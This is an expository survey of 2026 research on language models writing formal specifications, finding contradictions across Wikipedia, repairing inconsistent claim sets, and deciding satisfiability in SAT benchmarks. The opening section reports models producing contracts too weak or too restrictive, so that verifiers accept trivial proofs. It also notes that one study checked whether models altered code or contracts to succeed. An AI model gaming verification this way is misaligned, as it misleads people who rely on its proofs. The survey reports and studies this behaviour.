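*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a contract with both of the errors that make a proof easier. The function swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The model's precondition excludes valid characters such as "+" and "~". Its postcondition covers only lower-case letters and allows any capital letter as the result. OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, accepted the function, and would also have accepted one that always returns "A".

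*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports similar errors in specifications for programming-contest problems. In one problem, paired numbers must have no common factor greater than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex checked only that they were not both even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. In another, the task is to find the best rectangle, but the same model's specification didn't require the rectangle to be the best. Models also made preconditions too weak. One problem guarantees that nearly all the given rectangles share a common point, but two models omitted this guarantee, without which nobody could prove that a correct program works.

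Measuring how often such errors occur is difficult because someone has to know what the contract should have been. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on annotating functions for VeriFast, another verifier. The study included a manual check of whether the models had changed the code or its contract, since a model could otherwise succeed by proving something trivial. It also covered 354 failed attempts at a sample of 50 error-prone functions. Those failures were visible because the verifier rejected the results.

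*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared contracts for 110 Dafny programs with contracts written by experts, and also tested them automatically. The tests include statements that the verifier should be able to prove and others that it should not. For the withdrawal function, a positive test might state that taking 100 euros from a balance of 300 leaves 200. The contradictory contract would fail this test because 100 does not satisfy the precondition. A negative test might state that 250 euros remain. If the verifier proved that, the specification would have to contain an error, and the system would prompt the model to try again.

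The researchers analysed 165 failed attempts by the model Claude Opus 4.5 and concluded that the programs' original tests reliably exposed incorrect or incomplete contracts. In one example, the verifier accepted the program with a postcondition that was too weak and with another that was too strong, and only the tests revealed the errors. Testing a contract this way requires correct results for a few inputs, which are usually much easier to supply than the general rule. A contract can still pass every test and be wrong for an input that the tests don't cover.

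## Claims gathered from many documents

Most written knowledge is ordinary prose, which a solver cannot process. Checking a collection of documents for contradictions therefore requires splitting the text into separate claims and working out what each one means in context. Researchers now use language models for much of this work. They have used the models to look for contradictions across English Wikipedia and to make small sets of claims consistent by deleting as few claims as possible.

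### Searching Wikipedia for a conflicting statement

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. A language model extracts these facts from the articles as "atomic" facts, which are short statements that make sense on their own and contain a single piece of information.

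For example, a table in Wikipedia's article on the French title Duke of Châtellerault says the title was created in 1492. A fact-checking program that finds this table would mark the date as supported and stop. CLAIRE keeps searching and finds that the text of the same article gives 1515. An article about the first duke shows that he was born in 1492.

To check a fact, CLAIRE alternates between searching and reasoning about the results for up to ten steps. Each search retrieves 15 passages. CLAIRE can also look up a technical term or work out which of several people with the same name a passage is about. A language model then uses the passages to score the fact from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (clear conflict), so people can check the most suspicious facts first.

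Searching is necessary because comparing every fact with every other would take too long. The researchers' totals imply that English Wikipedia contains roughly 2.4 billion atomic facts, which form about 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Checking them all at a million comparisons per second would take about 90,000 years, even though the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of facts.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

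Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts picked at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 contradicted something else in the encyclopedia, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. At that rate, the whole encyclopedia would contain between 37.6 million and 121.9 million such facts.

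They applied the same method to two datasets for testing language models. In AmbigQA, where each question is supposed to have a unique answer in Wikipedia, 4.0% of the answers contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims labeled by whether Wikipedia supports them, 7.3% of the claims labeled "supported" also conflicted with other evidence in Wikipedia, so the label depended on which article someone consulted.

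These figures are lower bounds because people checked only the facts that CLAIRE flagged. The other 656 facts in the Wikipedia sample were counted as consistent, even if CLAIRE had missed a contradiction involving one of them. But the article's phrase "at least 3.3%" is a little too strong, since a random sample can by chance contain more contradictions than Wikipedia as a whole. It is safer to say that at least 1.6% of facts conflict with another, and that missed contradictions can only raise the true figure.

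CLAIRE probably misses some inconsistencies. The researchers used it to help build a dataset of 955 facts, which people then labelled by hand. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly in the half reserved for testing, where answering "consistent" every time would have scored 59.0%. The test was harder than checking random facts, because a filter had already removed those with no apparent conflict. CLAIRE used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

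False alarms were common too. People did not confirm a contradiction for 21 of the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample. In the labelled dataset, the system often confused people or places with the same name, and it sometimes treated rounding as a contradiction. The article also gives rates by subject, from 17.7% for history to 5.6% for mathematics, but these are rates of flagged claims, not confirmed contradictions.

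In practice, contradiction is easier to establish than consistency in Wikipedia, whereas the reverse holds for propositional clauses, where a satisfying assignment certifies consistency. Two passages are often enough to convince a reader that there is a contradiction, but nobody has anything like a satisfying assignment for an encyclopedia. The people who labelled the dataset reviewed an average of 21 passages for each fact they called consistent. Semnani and colleagues acknowledge that this is strong evidence rather than proof, because an exhaustive check was not feasible.

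### Contradictions the search can miss

Semnani and colleagues define a fact as inconsistent if some set of documents in the collection contradicts it, so the definition covers contradictions spread over several articles. "Contradicts" has to mean what a sensible reader would take it to mean, because in classical logic a single contradiction anywhere in Wikipedia would imply the negation of every fact, and every fact would then count as inconsistent.

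CLAIRE's search is narrower than this definition. Under its instructions, which Semnani and colleagues print in an appendix, the language model checks whether at least one document directly contradicts the claim. But the labelled dataset contains a case where a reader has to combine two articles to see that they conflict with a third. One article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another places the oldest deciphered sentence on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal impression to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century.

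Suppose an article about a small town states that exactly three Olympic medallists were born there, while four biographies each describe a different medallist born there. These five statements form a minimal inconsistent set, since any four of them can be true together. If CLAIRE started from the claim about the town, it might retrieve all four biographies and detect the contradiction. If it started from one of the biographies, the article about the town would appear consistent with it.

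Longer chains of statements are even harder to check, because some of the statements may have nothing in common with the fact that started the search. For example, ten articles might each state that one event came before another, and together imply that some event came before itself. No single article would look wrong, and the search might never retrieve all ten.

In the labelled dataset, 54.7% of the contradictions concerned numbers, and many of those were differences of one, such as dates a year apart. Only 2.7% were logical contradictions that a reader had to infer. These percentages may not hold for Wikipedia as a whole, because the search may find some kinds of contradiction more easily than others.

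### Deleting as few claims as possible

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies how to decide what to remove after a program finds a contradiction, in systems that collect claims from several documents before answering a question. The task is to find the largest subset of claims that can all be true together, which means deleting as few as possible. The general version divides the claims into "scopes", such as everything about one event, and requires consistency only within each scope. The experiments put all the claims in a single scope.

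A repair that deletes few claims may not delete the false ones. If three websites copy the same wrong population figure and a fourth gives the right one, the largest consistent subset keeps the three errors and drops the correct figure. He and colleagues point out that one can give each claim a weight, for example based on its source's reliability, and minimise the total weight removed, but this requires someone to choose the weights.

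### A contradiction that no pair reveals

He and colleagues prove that comparing claims two at a time cannot establish that a set is consistent. Their simplest example has three variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

- *A* ⊕ *B* = 1
- *B* ⊕ *C* = 1
- *C* ⊕ *A* = 1

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The three claims restate the problem of Ann, Ben and Cara, so any two can be true together, but all three cannot. The general proof uses the same construction as the example of eleven guests at ten tables.

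These are XOR constraints, also called parity constraints, which elimination solves quickly. Here it is enough to add the three equations, using the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. Each variable appears twice on the left, so the left side sums to 0. The three ones on the right sum to 1, which gives the contradiction 0 = 1.

The same calculation works for a ring of 1,001 variables in which each must differ from the next. Any 1,000 of those claims are consistent, but all 1,001 together are not, and a program can detect this with a thousand additions. The example shows that a contradiction can involve every claim in a set without being hard to find.

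Claims that pairs of things have different labels can be hard to check for contradictions when there are three or more possible labels. Deciding whether the claims can all be true is equivalent to deciding whether a graph can be coloured with that many colours so that connected points have different colours, which is NP-complete.

### Counting questions to a judge

In QXR, a method developed by He and colleagues, a program gives a language model a set of claims, and the model answers "consistent" or "inconsistent". The researchers measure the method's efficiency by the number of times it queries the model.

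The first version of their article, from January 2026, claimed that verifying global consistency takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. But a perfect judge that can read the whole set needs only one query to determine whether it is consistent. The exponential claim no longer appears in the abstract of the current version, and an appendix proves a much smaller lower bound for a different task, locating a conflict.

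Suppose there is exactly one minimal conflict of *k* claims among *N* claims. Each query has two possible answers, so *q* queries can distinguish at most 2^*q* possibilities. The number of queries needed to find the conflict is therefore at least log₂ of the number of ways to choose *k* claims from *N*. There are 56 ways to choose three claims from eight, so at least 6 queries are needed. There are about 166 million ways to choose three claims from a thousand, but the minimum rises only to 28 queries.

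Counting queries leaves out the work the judge must do to answer them. Each query is itself a consistency problem, so a method can use very few queries and still depend on a judge that solves an NP-complete problem correctly every time.

### QuickXplain on eight claims

QXR locates conflicts with QuickXplain, an algorithm Junker (2004) introduced in *QUICKXPLAIN*. Junker meant it for interactive programs, such as product configurators, that need to show users which of their requirements clash. It works with any solver that can test a set for consistency. Rodler (2020) notes in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* that people regularly find it hard to see why the algorithm works, and that nobody had previously published a proof that it does.

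Suppose there are eight claims about the history of a village, and these three contradict each other:

- Claim 2: The mill opened before the bridge.
- Claim 5: The bridge opened before the school.
- Claim 7: The school opened before the mill.

The other five claims are not part of the conflict. QuickXplain splits the list in half and repeatedly checks whether the claims outside a given group contradict each other. If they do, it can discard the group; otherwise, at least one claim in the group is needed for the conflict.

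| Claims in the query | Judge's answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict to find |
| 5 to 8 | Consistent | At least one of claims 1 to 4 is needed |
| 3 to 8 | Consistent | Claim 1 or claim 2 is needed |
| 2 to 8 | Inconsistent | Discard claim 1 and keep claim 2 |
| 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | Discard claims 3 and 4 |
| 2, 7, 8 | Consistent | Claim 5 or claim 6 is needed |
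| 2, 6, 7, 8 | Consistent | Keep claim 5 |
| 2, 5, 7, 8 | Inconsistent | Discard claim 6 |
| 2, 5 | Consistent | Claim 7 or claim 8 is needed |
| 2, 5, 8 | Consistent | Keep claim 7 |
| 2, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Discard claim 8 |

The search takes 11 queries, not counting repeated questions and a test of claim 2 on its own. Trying to remove each claim in turn is simpler and takes only 9, so QuickXplain has no advantage on a list this short. It needs fewer queries on longer lists because its query count grows in proportion to *k* log *N*. For a conflict of three among a thousand claims, the simple method takes 1,001 queries and QuickXplain takes several dozen.

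The algorithm depends on testing the claims that remain after a group is removed. The pseudocode in the first version of He and colleagues' article left out this test, so a program that followed it literally would have returned all eight claims as the conflict. The current version includes the test.

QuickXplain also assumes that the judge's answers are consistent with one another. Adding claims to an inconsistent set can never make it consistent, but a language model may call a small set inconsistent and then call a larger set that contains it consistent. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 are right is only 57%.

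The first version of the article proposed asking the judge each question several times and taking a majority vote. If the judge's errors are independent and it is right more than half the time, the probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. But a model that misinterprets a sentence once will probably do so again, so its errors are unlikely to be independent.

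### Hitting every conflict

A hitting set is a collection of claims that includes at least one from every minimal inconsistent set. He and colleagues prove that deleting a collection of claims restores consistency exactly when the collection is a hitting set, so the smallest repair is the smallest hitting set.

For example, five claims, *a* to *e*, might have three conflicts: {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*, *e*}. Claim *d* appears in all three, so deleting it resolves them all. Finding a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict, is NP-hard in general. But a greedy method that repeatedly deletes the claim in the most remaining conflicts often does well. With *m* conflicts, it never deletes more than 1 + ln *m* times as many claims as necessary, which is a factor of about 5.6 for 100 conflicts.

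That guarantee assumes that the method has a complete list of the conflicts, which can be huge. Suppose 30 people each claim to have won one of a competition's 14 prizes, and it is certain that each prize had only one winner. Any 14 of the claims can be true together, but any 15 contradict each other. Every choice of 15 claims is therefore a minimal inconsistent set, which makes 155,117,520 sets, the maximum possible for 30 claims.

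The claims are still easy to repair. For consistency, 16 people have to withdraw their claims, and any 16 will do. QXR works in rounds, so it would not list all the conflicts. In each round it finds one conflict in every inconsistent scope, deletes at least one claim from each of those conflicts, and checks again. With one scope and a perfect judge, it could repair the prize claims in 16 rounds, deleting one claim each time.

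However, working in rounds can lead to unnecessary deletions. In the example with five claims, a program that has found only {*a*, *b*, *d*} has no basis for choosing to delete *d* over the other two. If it deletes *a*, then finds {*b*, *c*, *d*} and deletes *b*, and finally finds {*c*, *d*, *e*} and deletes *c*, it has removed three claims when deleting *d* alone would have been enough.

He and colleagues show that the total number of queries is at most proportional to *I* × *m* × *k* log *N*, where *I* is the number of rounds, *m* is now the number of scopes and *k* is the size of the largest conflict QXR locates. If the judge is perfect, the remaining claims in each scope are consistent with each other. If the judge is unreliable, the only guarantee is that none of the conflicts QXR located remains intact.

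### What treewidth adds

The smallest repair can be easy to find if the conflicts overlap in a simple way. He and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each claim and a line between two points if some minimal conflict contains both claims. Treewidth measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. To calculate it, one covers the graph with overlapping groups of points, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Any two points joined by a line must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given point must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any possible arrangement.

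In the example with five claims, the bags can be the three conflicts, arranged in a row. Each has three claims, so the treewidth is 2. A program can go along the row and consider the 2³ = 8 ways to keep or delete the claims in each bag. It rules out any choice that keeps all three claims in a conflict, and makes sure that neighbouring bags agree about the claims they share. For treewidth *t*, each bag has at most 2^(*t*+1) combinations, so a program can quickly find an exact repair even for thousands of claims, provided that *t* is small.

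The prize claims are at the opposite extreme. Every two of them appear together in some conflict, so each of the 30 points is connected to all the others and the treewidth is 29. The method would have to check 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, even though a person can solve the problem by counting.

The theorem also requires a complete list of the minimal conflicts and a suitable arrangement of bags, both of which can be hard to obtain. He and colleagues suggest small treewidth as one possible explanation of why dividing up the claims can work well in practice, but they do not claim that real documents have it. The explanation seems reasonable for claims about unrelated people or events, which rarely conflict, but nobody has measured the treewidth of the conflicts in a large collection of documents.

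### Testing the method on real claims

He and colleagues compared QXR with direct judging on seven language models, using about 30 claims at a time. In direct judging, the model reads all the claims at once and lists those that are consistent with each other. Recall is the share of valid claims that a method keeps, and precision is the share of kept claims that are valid. F1 combines the two into one score.

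On claims from VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits, direct judging often deleted far too much. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, recall rose from 0.574 with direct judging to 0.968 with QXR. Five other models showed the same pattern to different degrees:

| Model | Recall, direct | Recall, QXR | Precision, direct | Precision, QXR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.956 |
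| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.877 | 0.983 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.955 | 0.968 |

QXR kept more valid claims with all five models, but its precision was slightly lower with four of them. The first version of the article lists the figures in the last row under a different model, Mixtral-8×7B, so it is unclear which of the two models produced them.

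Part of the gap may come from the instructions. For direct judging, the model was told to list facts that can all be true at the same time, but it wasn't told to make the list as long as possible, so a short, safe selection followed the prompt. The model also had to copy out every claim it kept, whereas QXR requires only one word per query.

He and colleagues tried other prompts on part of the VitaminC data. One asked the model to reason step by step, starting by looking for pairs of contradictory facts, and so steered it towards checking facts in pairs. Another combined several answers by majority vote, which lowered recall for all five models in the table.

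On claims from FEVER, however, an older fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with direct judging (F1 of 0.989) than with QXR (0.964). If a model can already handle the whole list at once, breaking the task into many queries may just give it more chances to make a mistake.

The retrieval test used RAMDocs, a dataset of questions for which the retrieved documents disagree. He and colleagues report that, across the three sources of claims, QXR kept substantially more valid claims than direct judging while maintaining high precision. Retrieval adds a problem that no hitting set can solve, because two documents may give different answers to an ambiguous question and both be right. For example, the documents don't contradict each other if one gives the birth year of a footballer and the other that of a politician with the same name.

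The main weakness of the VitaminC test is that each planted conflict is between just two claims. Thirty claims form only 435 pairs, so a program with a reliable judge could check every pair and find all the planted conflicts. He and colleagues left pairwise methods out of the comparison because such methods cannot certify a whole set, but they would have been a natural competitor on this data. The test shows that QXR can preserve valid claims, but not whether a language model can recognise a contradiction that depends on many premises.

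The first version of the article described artificial data that comes a little closer. Some of its planted conflicts involved three statements, such as a cycle of events in which each was said to come before the next, or the rule "exactly one of *X*, *Y* and *Z* holds" together with two of those three claims. These conflicts are still much smaller than the set of 55 premises about the dinner for eleven guests.

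## Language models asked whether statements can all be true

QXR works only as well as the language model that judges each set of claims. The conflicts planted in its VitaminC test involved two claims each, so the test doesn't show how well a model recognises a contradiction that depends on many statements. Theorists have worked out what the design of these models allows them to compute, and experimenters have tested them on formulas and puzzles whose answers a SAT solver can confirm.

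### One pass through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. A transformer produces each new token by passing the sequence through a fixed number of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens, and it does this for all tokens at the same time. A longer list of premises adds parallel work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of successive steps per new token stays the same.

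Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assumed that each number in the network has on the order of log *n* bits when the input has *n* tokens, and proved that a circuit of simple gates can compute whatever such a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate tests whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. As *n* increases, the number of gates grows only polynomially and the longest path through the circuit doesn't grow. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. The theorem uses the "uniform" version, in which one simple program can write out the circuit for every input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to numbers far more precise than real networks use.

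So no transformer of this kind can decide satisfiability in a single pass for lists of every length, unless uniform TC⁰ equals NP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but they must differ if P and NP do, because every problem in uniform TC⁰ is also in P.

The theorem also seems to rule out much easier checks in a single pass. An ordinary program can test in linear time whether a set of Horn clauses can all be true, but a single pass cannot do so for every input length unless uniform TC⁰ equals P, which is also unsettled but widely doubted. In a chain of a thousand rules, each rule may need the conclusion of the one before it, and a network with a hundred layers cannot apply them one at a time. The small number of successive steps therefore limits a single pass even on problems well short of NP-complete. A single pass can check a given assignment of truth values, because the network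 can evaluate all the clauses in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a large model might still check short lists in one pass. The result also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output before it answers, which is how people now use these models for difficult problems.

### Writing out the search

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so 500 tokens of reasoning allow 500 passes in a row. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P with a polynomial number of steps. P includes satisfiability for Horn clauses and for two-literal clauses, but it includes satisfiability in general only if P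 equals NP. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), so they can decide satisfiability as a solver does, though perhaps only after exponentially many steps.

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer that uses backtracking search to check whether statements can all be true. It represents each clause as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every literal in the clause. A second row has a one for every literal that the guesses so far have not made false. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still be true.

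In the example of the five colleagues, clause 1 was (¬*p* ∨ ¬*r* ∨ *s*). Once the transformer has written that Priya and Rosa come, the count for this clause is 1, so Sam must come too. Clause 3 was (¬*s* ∨ ¬*t*). If Sam and Tom both come, its count is 0, which is a conflict. Attention can compute these counts for all the clauses in one pass. The transformer then writes its next token, which may be a deduction, a new guess, an instruction to backtrack or the final answer.

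This takes only seven layers. For *p* variables, the transformer needs at most *p* × 2^(*p*+1) tokens of reasoning, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In tests on random formulas near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables, it answered every one correctly using fewer than 8*p* × 2^(0.08*p*) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. That bound is still exponential, but its factor of 2^(0.08*p*) doubles only with every 12 or 13 extra variables.

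Pan and colleagues set the weights of this transformer by hand. They also trained small models on half a million written-out searches. They tested these models on pairs of formulas that differ in one token, only one of which is consistent, so that a model could not succeed by guessing from a formula's length or general appearance. Models trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables, or with 11 to 15, gave the right answer on more than 99% of formulas in the same range, but their accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than they had seen in training. So even though a transformer can represent a search, it may not learn one that works at every size.

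### An assignment, a proof or a verdict

A model asked whether a list of statements is consistent can write down an assignment that makes them all true, prove that no such assignment exists, or just answer "consistent" or "inconsistent". Anyone can check an assignment or a formal proof, however unreliable the model is. If the model gives only a verdict, how far to trust it depends on the model's record on similar lists.

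In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find assignments that satisfy randomly generated 3-SAT formulas. They turned each formula into a problem about ordering food, with each clause represented by a person with likes and dislikes. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is satisfied if the group orders nachos or ratatouille, or does not order pie. The model had to list which dishes to order and which to leave out, or return two empty lists if no choice satisfied everyone.

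The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10% near the threshold where random formulas change from mostly consistent to mostly inconsistent. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was more accurate there than the other models were on easy formulas. No formula had more than 10 variables, so the largest truth table had 1,024 lines, and a SAT solver would solve any of the formulas almost instantly.

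R1's written reasoning looked like a real search, with guesses, deductions and backtracking, but it sometimes stopped before trying every branch. In one case it labeled a consistent formula inconsistent because every branch it had tried led to a contradiction. It also made bookkeeping errors, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, or treating a variable as still set after undoing the guess that had set it. An answer of "inconsistent" reached this way can be correct without being proved, and the test did not check for proof, since it accepted an empty list as the correct answer for any inconsistent formula.

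### SATBench

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, scored verdicts and explanations separately. Their 2,100 puzzles come from formulas that GPT-4o turned into short stories. One example has these four conditions:

- Carol performs in rock.
- If Carol performs in rock, Bob performs in jazz.
- If Bob performs in jazz, Alice performs in jazz.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.

A model that labels a puzzle consistent has to give an assignment, and one that labels it inconsistent has to explain why. GPT-4o judges whether the assignment works, or whether the explanation matches a minimal inconsistent set found by a solver. The table gives the percentage of all puzzles of each kind that each model got right.

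| Model | Consistent: verdict | Consistent: assignment | Inconsistent: verdict | Inconsistent: explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 74.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly called 83% of the consistent puzzles consistent, but its assignment worked for only 46%. Wei and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer "consistent" without having found an assignment. Part of the gap may come from the judge, which treated every variable the model didn't mention as false, so it could reject a good but incomplete answer. In a sample of 100 puzzles, people agreed with 93% of its judgements. An explanation the judge accepts is still not a proof that a program could check step by step.

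Verdicts alone can be uninformative even when they look accurate. On puzzles with 31 to 50 clauses, GPT-4o correctly classified 81.1% of the consistent ones and 18.9% of the inconsistent ones. If it always gave one of the two answers, it labeled 81.1% of each kind "consistent", so its answers gave no information about which puzzles were consistent.

The best model, o4-mini, was right about 91.1% of the consistent puzzles of this length and 65.0% of the inconsistent ones. Half of the puzzles were inconsistent, but contradictions may be much rarer in practice. Suppose o4-mini checked 10,000 lists of similar difficulty, of which 100 were inconsistent. At the same error rates, it would correctly flag 65 lists and wrongly flag about 880, so about 7% of its "inconsistent" verdicts would be right.

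### Noticing a contradiction nobody asked about

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested models on contradictory directions. Each statement gave one place's position relative to another, such as five units east and two units north. Nineteen such statements are enough to link 20 places in a chain, and a twentieth can contradict them. The model had to give the relative position of two of the places or answer that the information was inconsistent.

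| Model | Contradictions noticed in 380 samples |
|---|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| o4-mini | 99% |

This task involves no search. A model can find the contradiction by following the directions around the loop and adding up the distances, which should total zero. But it can also answer the question about the two places using only the statements that connect them, so some of the weaker models may have missed the contradiction because they didn't use all the statements.

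The scores measure only the models' verdicts. Every sample was contradictory, so a program that always printed "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the models wrongly called consistent directions inconsistent. Twenty places have exactly 380 ordered pairs, so the samples may all be questions about one map. If so, the 99% score is strong evidence about that map but weaker evidence about contradictory directions in general.

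### Newer tests

Studies from 2026 have tried to separate these abilities more carefully. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven public models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. A model that called a formula consistent also had to supply an assignment of truth values that satisfied it, because a bias towards answering "consistent" can make a model's verdicts overstate how well it reasons. Phi4-reasoning-plus often reached its output limit before giving a usable answer, even for formulas of moderate size.

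The same bias appears in *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026). Among its hardest formulas, Llama3-70B correctly classified 52.6% of the consistent ones and 15.9% of the inconsistent ones. It called 80% of the inconsistent ones consistent, and reframing the task in the prompt made this error more common. The paper suggests that the model was using a procedure for checking assignments when it needed to prove that no assignment satisfies the formula.

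*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models for the proofs themselves. Some of its problems contain contradictions about odd and even numbers that appear only when all the statements are taken together. For example, suppose five guests at a party each report that they shook hands with an odd number of the other guests. Any four of the reports can be true together, but all five cannot, because five odd numbers have an odd sum and the total must be even, since each handshake is counted by two people. According to the study, clause-based solvers and language models both do badly on such contradictions because neither has a reliable way to add up odd and even across a whole list. On one problem with 24 premises, OpenAI's model o3 gave no proof and replied that a short one was impossible.

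Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, judged about 30 claims well in experiments by He and colleagues, but finding conflicts between pairs of claims is much easier than deciding whether formulas near the threshold can be satisfied. The results for older models therefore don't reliably show how current ones would do on these problems.

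### Search or length?

If a model's errors come from the difficulty of the search, they should be most common near the threshold for random formulas, and Hazra and colleagues found that they were. Length alone cannot explain this pattern, because accuracy recovers beyond the threshold even as formulas with the same number of variables keep getting longer. However, very long formulas are nearly always inconsistent, so a model can do well on them by answering "inconsistent" whenever a formula is long. Hazra and colleagues saw signs that some models did this.

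Their results for consistent formulas are more convincing because that shortcut doesn't help there. The ordinary models found an assignment more often when a larger share of all assignments worked, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* examines more generally whether accuracy and F1 can reliably measure reasoning on such formulas.

Accuracy on SATBench fell as the number of clauses grew, but this is weak evidence about how well models search. The average puzzle has 36 variables and only 21 clauses. A random list of three-literal clauses with so few clauses per variable would almost certainly be consistent and easy to solve. Many of the inconsistent puzzles therefore probably rely on very short clauses, as in the example with Carol, Bob and Alice, where each step follows from the one before without guessing. The average puzzle is also 555 words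 long, so keeping track of the conditions may be a larger part of the task than searching.

The contradictory directions show that models can fail even when the problem requires no search. To separate the effect of length from that of search difficulty, an experimenter could add unrelated statements while keeping the contradiction the same, then make the contradiction harder to find while keeping the length the same. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* takes this approach by varying the clauses that determine the answer separately from the rest.

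### Translating the statements for a solver

A model can also leave the search to a solver and only translate the statements into logic. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the food-ordering problems into clauses for the solver MiniSAT. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every ratio of clauses to variables, including those where models working alone did worst. But ordinary prose is much harder to translate than the preferences in these problems, which all followed the same template. Hazra and colleagues note that a simple program could have translated them.

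SATBench contains an example of what can go wrong, although there the model translated from logic into English. The clause meant that if Dr Brown is on one project, he is also on another. GPT-4o wrote that if he is *not* on the first project, he is on the second. Let *a* mean that he is on project A and *b* that he is on project B. The correct clause is (¬*a* ∨ *b*), and the wrong one is (*a* ∨ *b*). This mistake can hide a contradiction or invent one, depending on the other statements:

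| Other statements | With the correct clause | With the wrong clause |
|---|---|---|
| He is on A. He is not on B. | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| He is not on A. He is not on B. | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The solver makes no mistake in any of these cases, and it can supply a valid certificate for each answer. But the certificate applies only to the clauses the solver received, which may not mean the same as the original sentences.

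People checked a sample of 100 SATBench puzzles that had already passed two automatic tests, and found 97% of the translations accurate. In one of those tests, a model translated the story back into clauses and a solver checked whether the verdict matched the original. A mistranslation that doesn't change the verdict passes this test. Small error rates also add up in long lists. If each of 50 sentences independently has a 1% chance of being mistranslated, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong.

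Some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. In SATBench, Wei and colleagues use the condition "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz" for a clause that allows both parts to be true. A reader who takes "either … or" to mean that exactly one part is true would find a contradiction if other statements made both true. Wei and colleagues instruct models not to assume such restrictions, but people writing ordinary documents rarely explain which meaning they intend.

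### Repairing a translation

Some mistakes are easy to notice because the solver rejects the input. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model that spent ten turns rewriting an 80-line translation of 12 facts and 12 rules about seven people. It kept omitting one symbol's declaration and misplacing the brackets in two of the rules. A missing declaration produces an error message, but the solver can accept a formula even if a misplaced bracket has changed its meaning.

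In the same study, the solver found a set of premises inconsistent with both a claim and its negation, as in the "impossible" result of Amazon's checks. After training, a model treated this as a sign that the premises might contradict each other. It tested them alone and confirmed that they did.

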